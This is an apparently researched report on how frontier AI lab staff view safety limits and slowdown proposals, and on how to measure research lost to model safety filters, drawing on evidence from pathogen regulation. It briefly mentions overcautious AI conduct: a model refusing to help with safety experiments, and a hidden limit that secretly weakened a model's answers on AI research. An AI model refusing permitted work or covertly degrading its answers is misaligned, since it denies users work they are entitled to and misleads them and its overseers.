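The open letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Dario Amodei, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

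Many executives were involved in the statement, so it is not purely staff testimony. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

Most lab employees did not sign the statement. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces a rough first-day count, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz thinks a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed, possibly because the organisers concentrated on them. These percentages can't show what most staff think, because some people who didn't sign may have disagreed and others may never have seen the statement.

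Even the signatories disagree with one another, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thinks deliberately slowing AI down would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a careful plan than a sudden reaction to a crisis.

### Researchers who train models

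Researchers who train models have to deal with paused runs, stricter security and checks on their training environments. But those who have spoken publicly mostly complain about competition between the labs.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had worked on training models for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

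The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. His testimony about Anthropic is therefore mostly a prediction. He also said that staff use fear of OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead, and he thought this fear was sometimes excessive.

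Other training researchers have stayed and support having a way to slow down. akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) includes the 70 comments that signatories had published by the end of the first day. In one, Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of the work every month and that "it seems prudent to have the ability to slow down deliberately". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. In a separate post, Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now "kind of" wished they were harder to find.

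These researchers want a limit that would also bind their competitors. If only one lab pauses, its researchers lose time while a rival catches up, but a pause at every lab leaves their relative position roughly unchanged. All three wrote before OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August, so their comments don't show how training staff felt after the company stopped their runs.

### Alignment researchers

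Alignment researchers often join a frontier lab because it gives them access to unreleased models, a lot of computing power and experienced colleagues. In return, they usually accept less freedom to choose their projects, and the lab may stop them from publishing.

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that his superalignment team had been short of computing power. He also wrote that the company's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had for some time disagreed with its leaders about priorities. Leike then joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research.

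Two of Anthropic's alignment researchers publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

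Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and other serious researchers give much lower ones. But it isn't far from estimates from researchers outside the labs. Nolan compares it with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

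Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that he thought researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies continue anyway because of commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors will get ahead. He also claimed that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He is well placed to judge this at Anthropic, but he gave no figures, and it may not be true of other labs.

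Neither Hubinger nor Marks announced he was leaving. Staying makes sense if they think their work reduces the danger and that Anthropic would build similar models without them. Coxon thinks working on the models helps drive the race, and he urged other researchers to consider whether "it's happening anyway" is a good enough reason to continue.

Several alignment researchers say they lack time more than anything else. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint" every few months to prevent new risks, and that some future problems will take longer to solve. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team at Google that works on supervising advanced AI, thinks extra time would help because the problem is solvable but needs more research.

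Alignment researchers would benefit from slower AI development, but limits on their access to models would hinder their work. They can therefore consistently support a slowdown and still object when a lab halts all testing after an incident, or when a model refuses to help with safety experiments.

### Staff who build and test safeguards

Safeguards staff build many of the limits that other people complain about, such as filters and monitoring systems. They also face limits when security rules restrict the tools they need for testing.

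Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in his farewell letter that the world was "in peril" from AI, bioweapons and several connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to act on one's values, in himself, at Anthropic and in wider society, and he described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".

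The newsletter post *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns*, by armageddonprose, took this to mean that Anthropic faced pressure to set aside safety to stay competitive. That reading is plausible given Sharma's job, but he mentions neither safety rules nor competitors in the quoted passage. He did not describe a particular safeguard that the company had weakened or a project it had stopped. He also wrote with satisfaction about helping to put defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism into use.

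Staff who test models are more specific about the pace. Matthew Rahtz of Google has evaluated AI capabilities for three years and still found the recent pace "a shock". Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned models at OpenAI, wrote that new models raise the possible damage from misuse and misalignment every couple of weeks. He worried that protections would not keep up, and he thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, a much stronger position than that of the statement he signed.

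Others wanted to know what they were being asked to support. Lauren Deason, who works on evaluations at Meta, wrote that people would need "much more clarity" about what the ability to pace AI development means. This matters in practice to evaluation staff, who would probably have to design the tests that trigger a slowdown. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, warned against arbitrary thresholds that miss the real risk while "stifling innovation".

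### Product staff

Product teams experience safety limits as delayed launches and missing features. In 2026, Anthropic froze most new product features until teams met security criteria, and OpenAI shelved adult mode after its vice president of product policy opposed it.

Product managers have said little publicly about these decisions. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did product managers at Google and Meta and several people in sales. This shows that some commercial staff support having a way to slow down. But none of the 70 people who commented gave product manager as a job title, so the list doesn't show what these signatories think of the limits on their own products.

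Product staff may stay silent partly because they have other ways to get a limit changed. A manager who thinks a filter is too strict can show colleagues how many customers it blocks. The company has a commercial reason to listen, so the manager has little reason to go public.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali, Christin and colleagues, draws on interviews with technology company staff whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention in companies that organised work around product launches, and raising a problem shortly before a launch could be risky for their careers. They also found ethics hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. The study covers technology companies in general, and the frontier labs now have formal safety reviews that many of those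 companies lacked.

Grace Atwood, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote in July 2026 that safety gets well-intentioned but brief attention "before it's right back to the race again". She proposed that the whole industry move more of its effort into safety research, without necessarily slowing research overall.

### Policy and economics researchers

Policy and economics researchers rarely need dangerous capabilities for their work, so they mainly face limits on what they can publish. Tom Cunningham, for example, left OpenAI's economics team in 2025 because he felt it was becoming an advocacy arm of the company.

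Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, left in October 2024 partly because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He had helped write OpenAI's publication rules and thought some restrictions were reasonable for a company, but they had become too much for him. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for artificial general intelligence. His explanation gave at least as much weight to independence as to safety, though some people took his departure mainly as a protest about safety. He continued his policy research outside the company, so the public probably gained some of it.

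Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 as it began testing advertising in ChatGPT. In an essay for the *New York Times*, she wrote that people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them. She didn't consider advertising wrong in itself. She also felt that OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer, which suggests the company had lost interest in some of her research. But her stated objection was to its business model, and any claim that a safety rule or publication review had blocked her work would be a guess.

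Staff who work on policy also defend limits, with conditions. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought slowing AI research deserved serious consideration but hoped the government's powers would not be "expansive or excessive". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI startup, warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI. Dean Ball, who had criticised Anthropic's hidden limit on AI research in June, signed the statement as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to plan for one. His two positions are compatible, because a public rule for every lab differs from one company secretly weakening its answers.

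### What interviews and surveys add

Interviews can reach people who would never post a resignation letter. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers interviewed worked at frontier labs, four had done so in the past, and most of the others were academics.

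Twenty of the study's 25 participants counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Participants at frontier labs said they regularly discussed it at work, and some said their leaders encouraged this. One was impressed that leaders raised the subject themselves. This gives some support to Hubinger's and Marks's claim that concern is widespread inside the labs. But the study doesn't disclose participants' employers, so it can't confirm Coxon's contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic.

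The researchers also asked whether labs would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 participants with clear answers, half expected labs to keep such models to themselves and a fifth expected a public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, saying that 17 of 25 expected labs to reserve these models increasingly for internal or government use. In explaining their expectations, participants mentioned the wish to keep a competitive advantage in 12 interviews, a shortage of computing power in 10, and security or the fear of spreading capabilities in only 6. Many participants evidently expect labs to withhold their best models at least partly for commercial reasons.

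Participants disagreed about red lines, meaning limits that trigger a strong response from companies or governments when a model crosses them. One lab researcher thought verifying that companies were following such rules would be "a nightmare". Almost all participants favoured more transparency, such as reports on how far a lab has automated its research.

The study has several weaknesses as evidence about lab staff. The researchers found ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and they looked for people who had thought about the subject. One researcher developed the categories alone, and an AI model sorted some of the answers. David Krueger, a co-author, founded a nonprofit concerned with AI risk and has strong views on the topic. The most important weakness is that the interviews were about a future risk, and nobody asked participants which of their own projects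 a safety rule had delayed or stopped.

Seven current lab researchers are also too few to show what is rare. Suppose that one lab researcher in ten thinks safety reviews regularly block good work. Even in a random sample of seven, the chance of missing all of them is

0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

or about 48%. The study could therefore easily have missed that opinion even if it had asked about it.

Earlier studies mostly covered safety experts in general. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Mistakes that some of them attributed to the safety movement included encouraging a race by supporting the leading AI companies, and campaigning for an unhelpful pause. McLean chose people partly for their range of opinions and partly because they were easy to reach, and all of them took the risk of catastrophe at least somewhat seriously.

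*Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. People who agree on that principle can still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough, as the labs' own staff were doing about real models by 2026.

### Researchers who say that safety rules blocked good work

The best-known accounts of safety reviews holding back capability researchers are several years old. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 after executives repeatedly refused to release their chatbot, partly for safety reasons. In November 2022, Meta took down its public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, after three days. Users had shown that it produced convincing nonsense. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained sarcastically that people could no longer have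 fun by misusing it. But outside criticism did more than any internal review to end the demo, and researchers could still download the model.

Some more recent complaints from capability researchers are about commercial limits. DeepMind scientists objected to publication rules that protect Gemini, and some OpenAI teams were frustrated by rules that kept projects secret from colleagues. Neither case shows that a safety review stopped good research.

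None of the 70 comments on *Pacing the Frontier* describes a worthwhile project that a safety rule had blocked. This is very weak evidence that such cases are rare, since researchers with that complaint had little reason to sign. But several signatories worried about future rules. One OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, supported the statement but promised to resist a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, did not want the United States to slow down while competitors carried on.

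Field and colleagues heard similar worries. A frontier lab researcher told them that any capability threshold set now might soon look silly, and that banning further progress could do harm. A former lab researcher thought that red lines could handicap beneficial work if set too early but would be useless if set too late. These are reasonable objections to fixed thresholds, but they are predictions, so they can't be used to estimate how much research existing rules have stopped.

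### Who speaks and who stays silent

Public testimony probably overrepresents staff who think the limits are too weak. Someone who believes a company is endangering lives has a strong reason to warn the public. A researcher who thinks safety reviews are too slow can move to a less cautious company, and might look reckless if they complained in public.

In a hypothetical lab, 200 researchers want stricter safety limits and 200 want looser ones. If 5% of the first group and 0.5% of the second speak publicly, outsiders will hear from ten people who want stricter limits and one who wants looser limits, even though the two opinions are equally common.

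Money also affects who speaks. Lab staff receive part of their pay as company shares, which they earn gradually. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received his first shares. He pointed out that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, which is a good answer to critics who see such warnings as marketing. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as openly. A colleague with a family and several years of unearned shares would have had to give up much more to do the same.

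Contracts have added to the financial risk of criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not take anyone's shares and released former employees from the promise.

The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter about such agreements, six of them anonymously. According to The Hill, they wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies themselves. They asked companies to stop banning criticism related to risk. The clauses that DeepMind employees found in their contracts in 2026 show that not every lab had done so.

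Even people who support an approved message can be reluctant to give their names. On the first day of *Pacing the Frontier*, nearly a quarter of the signatories (267 of 1,134) were anonymous, although OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the statement. Staff who disagree with their employers presumably have more reason to hide. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and express more fear in private. If so, official statements understate the concern.

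Selection also happens before anyone resigns, because people who believe strongly in the power of AI are more likely to join frontier labs, according to participants in Field and colleagues' study. Their colleagues then reinforce that belief. Nathan Lambert, writing on Interconnects, thinks that a substantial group of lab employees share Coxon's views, though perhaps not a majority, but he also finds many of them out of touch and thinks their surroundings distort their forecasts. Insiders can see unreleased models, so their accounts of what those models can do now are more reliable than their predictions of whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

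In a better study, researchers would draw names at random from the labs' staff lists and guarantee anonymity. They would ask each person which projects a safety rule had stopped, delayed or changed in the past year, whether they thought the rule was justified, and which risks their team had accepted to launch on time. The labs would have to provide the lists and let the researchers publish the answers.

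## How much research is lost: substitutes, delay and evidence from other sciences

A biologist whose question gets a refusal may lose a whole project, an afternoon or nothing at all, so counting refusals doesn't measure lost research. Someone has to estimate what researchers would have produced without the limit. The usual method, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares two similar groups before and after the limit began:

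effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

Suppose virologists published 100 papers in the year before a filter was introduced and 110 in the year after. Over the same period, output in plant biology, whose questions the filter does not affect, rose from 100 papers to 125. The virologists published more than before, but the estimated effect of the filter is 10 − 25 = −15 papers. This estimate is reliable only if both fields would otherwise have grown equally fast.

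### The nearest studies of AI

No published study appears to have measured a safety limit on an AI model in this way. The nearest equivalent is a study of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which the country's data protection authority imposed on privacy grounds in April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used records of over 8,000 people on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to compare programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks.

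The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a margin of error from roughly 10% to 90%. Only about 2.4% of these users released anything on a given day, and broader measures of activity showed no significant change. The quick recovery is easier to believe, since people had a way around the ban.

Scientists get around such bans too. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) searched scientific preprints for words typical of early ChatGPT. By August 2023, about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT use, and use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI restricts access, such as China and Russia. Demand may have been higher there because fewer scientists write easily in English, but among Asian countries with similarly high expected demand, use was still higher in the restricted ones.

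Users can get around a country's ban with software that disguises their location, but that software doesn't help with a filter that screens questions. A virologist blocked by such a filter needs verified access or a different model, so these studies probably understate how much a filter disrupts work.

### A better test

Studies of political limits on science have better research designs. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) examined the China Initiative, a 2018 American policy that made research with Chinese partners harder. They compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans, and estimated that the policy reduced the first group's yearly citations by 6%.

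*Science under Threat?* (2026) shows how to tell lost research from research that moved to another subject. After American policy changes in early 2025, economists in the United States produced fewer papers on gender, race and the environment, relative to economists in Britain. The number of papers they wrote on other topics did not increase, which suggests that they wrote less instead of switching topics. The difference between the two kinds of paper narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

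Researchers could do a similar study of AI using a change Anthropic made in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic loosened the model's biology filter that month but kept blocking virology and toxicology. Researchers could compare biologists who gained access with virologists who did not. They would need to count something that appears sooner than papers, such as completed data analyses, because papers take months to appear and the filter may change again before then.

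Small losses would still be hard to detect. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

where s is how much output normally varies between people and d is the difference the study should detect. If s equals the average output and a filter cuts output by 5%, each group needs 16 × 20² = 6,400 people. For a 20% cut, 400 are enough. Comparing each person with their own earlier output reduces these numbers, but a 5% loss in a small field could easily go unnoticed.

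The cleanest test would be to admit suitable applicants to Anthropic's life sciences scheme in random order and compare those admitted early with those still waiting. Anthropic could do this if it has more suitable applicants than it can process.

### What an open model can replace

Until someone runs such a study, the best guide to how much research is lost is the quality of the open-weight models researchers can use instead. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap at six to seven months in October (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

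These figures come from benchmarks and don't show how far open models trail in virology or protein design. The one comparison by working biologists, on how saponin breaks open human cells, favoured the open models, but bede.im ran the two winning models at their maximum effort setting and Opus 5 one level lower. Kimi K3, an open model, scored 75% at that lower setting, the same as Opus 5.

Price was no obstacle, since the whole comparison cost $4.59. DeepSeek's winning answer cost five cents and took three and a half minutes. But some hospitals and companies may forbid staff to send data to an outside service, and running a large open model in-house takes expensive hardware.

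Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers switch models after a refusal. Begeek reported that some cybersecurity researchers have switched. The wide use of open models in language technology papers is weaker evidence of switching after refusals, because many of those researchers probably chose open models for their price or because they could modify them.

### How much help a biologist stands to lose

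A researcher whose request is blocked loses at most the help the model would have given. Most trials that measure this help were designed to test whether AI makes biological attacks easier, so their results are hard to apply to everyday research.

Experts now do much better on written biology tasks when they have an AI model. In a trial Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, PhD-level biologists planned for an imaginary biological catastrophe. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. In an earlier trial, experts using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as experts without it. Two years before, OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on 50 experts and 50 students, and neither group improved by as much as one point out of ten.

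The gain of 0.27 in the Mythos Preview trial is therefore an upper limit on the loss, and a weaker model would reduce it.

There is less evidence from laboratory work. In Active Site's 2025 study, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, and those with chatbots did an estimated 1.42 times as well. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the chatbots may not have helped. No published trial appears to have tested trained biologists in the laboratory, where virologists spend most of their time. Current models are also better than the ones in these trials, so the most that a block can set back research today is unknown.

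### American rules for dangerous pathogens

Researchers have measured how safety rules affected research in microbiology. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with ties to a white supremacist group, used a forged letterhead to order plague bacteria from an American supplier, and received them. Congress responded with rules on transferring dangerous organisms. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, two more laws required laboratories to register any listed organism or toxin, known as a select agent, and staff to pass background checks.

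In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias and three colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, measured the effects. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, excluding those the rules would not affect, such as review articles. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and isn't on the list. They then divided the number of papers by research funding, using figures from two databases of federal grants. The table gives their results as reported by Morse (2015) in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, along with the increase in cost calculated from them.

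| Organism | Under the rules? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole increase. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

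Total output still rose markedly because the government spent far more on both organisms after 2001, so anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the rules had done no harm. In a hypothetical case where anthrax funding rises from $10 million to $100 million, output at the rates in the table rises from 170 papers to 300. If efficiency had fallen only as much as it did for *Klebsiella*, the larger budget would have paid for about 1,100.

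Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and helped lead the committee behind the first rules, doubts that the rules caused the whole loss of efficiency. Dias and colleagues did not account for the kind of research or for the rising cost of animals and high-security laboratories. Universities were also making scientists pay more of their salaries from grants, though this should have affected *Klebsiella* research too. A sudden increase in funding can itself lower the number of papers per dollar, since new laboratories take years to publish. The rules probably caused part of the loss, but the data can't show how much.

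Scientists' own accounts suggest that biosecurity laws have had at least some effect on research. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that some scientists told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that paperwork had doubled the time their projects took. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, said that clearance to enter a high-security laboratory took about a month in 1998 and six to nine months by 2010. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades.

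Contrary to predictions, scientists did not leave the field in large numbers, and a few powerful institutions did not come to control access to it, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010). New authors arrived, but turnover rose in a way it did not in *Klebsiella* research. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola research and shrank for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The decline is surprising because the rules affected that work least, but they may have discouraged collaborations that they did not forbid.

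Counting papers misses some losses. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, heard from institutions that had cut back on visiting scientists or given up select agents, and from researchers who had moved to unregulated work to avoid delays. They spoke to too few people to say how common these changes were, and they found little or no quantitative data on them. Yet in another survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate select agents.

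### The pause on gain-of-function funding

On 17 October 2014, after a series of laboratory safety lapses, the United States paused funding for some gain-of-function research, experiments that give a pathogen a new ability. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Agencies could exempt a project if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security", according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with reviews of individual proposals (*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*).

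In its announcement, the U.S. Government (2014) accepted that such studies help scientists judge which viruses could cause a pandemic. But no study appears to have measured how the three-year pause affected research. The pause applied only to American funding, and CSET found that about half of the papers in this area had American-affiliated authors, so a study could use the other half as a comparison group. CSET also found that scientists use the same procedures to weaken viruses as to strengthen them, often in the same study, so a limit on one kind of work is likely to affect the other.

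The available evidence is testimony from scientists. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports scientists saying that changing policies had delayed or discouraged even lower-risk studies of flu and coronaviruses. Troy Sutton, who had just finished a study of bird flu, told his wife it might be time to leave academic research, according to the NZ Herald. He stayed and opened his own lab in 2017.

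Others in his position may not have stayed. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied laboratories that depended on a single large federal grant. When funding stopped for more than 30 days, the chance that a staff member was no longer working in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, or 40%. For about half of those affected, the change appeared to be permanent. A delay of a few weeks can therefore cause a lasting loss if people's salaries depend on the project. OpenAI's researchers presumably kept their salaries during the 2026 pause in training, so this risk is greater for academics.

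### What carries over to AI

The pathogen studies suggest measuring the efficiency of research instead of its total output. AI is likely to increase the number of biology papers even if filters hold some back, just as new funding increased the number of papers on anthrax. The studies also suggest tracking research on subjects close to the restricted one, because both pathogen policies seem to have discouraged some of it.

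The size of the loss probably doesn't carry over from other sciences to AI, because a researcher whom Claude refuses can try another model within a minute, while a scientist who needs live anthrax bacteria has no legal way around the rules.

AI companies also correct their limits faster. From 2005, the American rules applied the same controls to every listed organism, however dangerous. The president did not order agencies to separate out the most dangerous ones until 2010, and a panel chose 13. Anthropic, by contrast, narrowed its biology filter after two months.

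But a company can impose a limit just as quickly and without asking anyone. In 1996 the government published its first select agent rules in draft, and the American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 members for comments. The people affected by Anthropic's hidden limit on AI research had no chance to comment. Dias and colleagues could also use public records of grants and papers, whereas only the AI companies know whom their filters stopped and what they asked.

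Limits on training are even harder to study. Some risks from AI arise during development, as Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) point out in *Catching bugs*, a report on what AI regulators can learn from the select agent rules. If a lab stops a project during development, outsiders may have nothing to compare.

### Harm prevented

The lost research has to be weighed against any attacks and accidents that safety limits prevented, which nobody can count directly. American laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released select agents between 2004 and 2010, and none involved theft. One of 3,412 shipments was confirmed lost, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed the sample.

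This record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the rules prevented thefts. If thefts happened on average once every ten years without the rules, there would still be about a 50% chance (e^−0.7) of seeing none in seven years. The rules also have known gaps. Someone with microbiological training can isolate many of the listed organisms from nature, and the FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a researcher at an army laboratory who had legitimate access.

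An AI company can see more than a pathogen regulator because it can read the requests it blocks, but it can't tell what a person would have done with the answer or whether they got it elsewhere. If open models without effective safeguards match the best closed model within a few months, a filter on the closed model mostly gives people time to make the defensive preparations that Toner describes.

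Open models may not help both groups equally, though. Joshua Quick could use the open models' answers about saponin because he knew enough to find their mistakes. A novice planning an attack would have more trouble telling a good answer from a bad one. A filter could therefore hinder novices without hindering expert researchers much, but it would do much less to stop a malicious expert.
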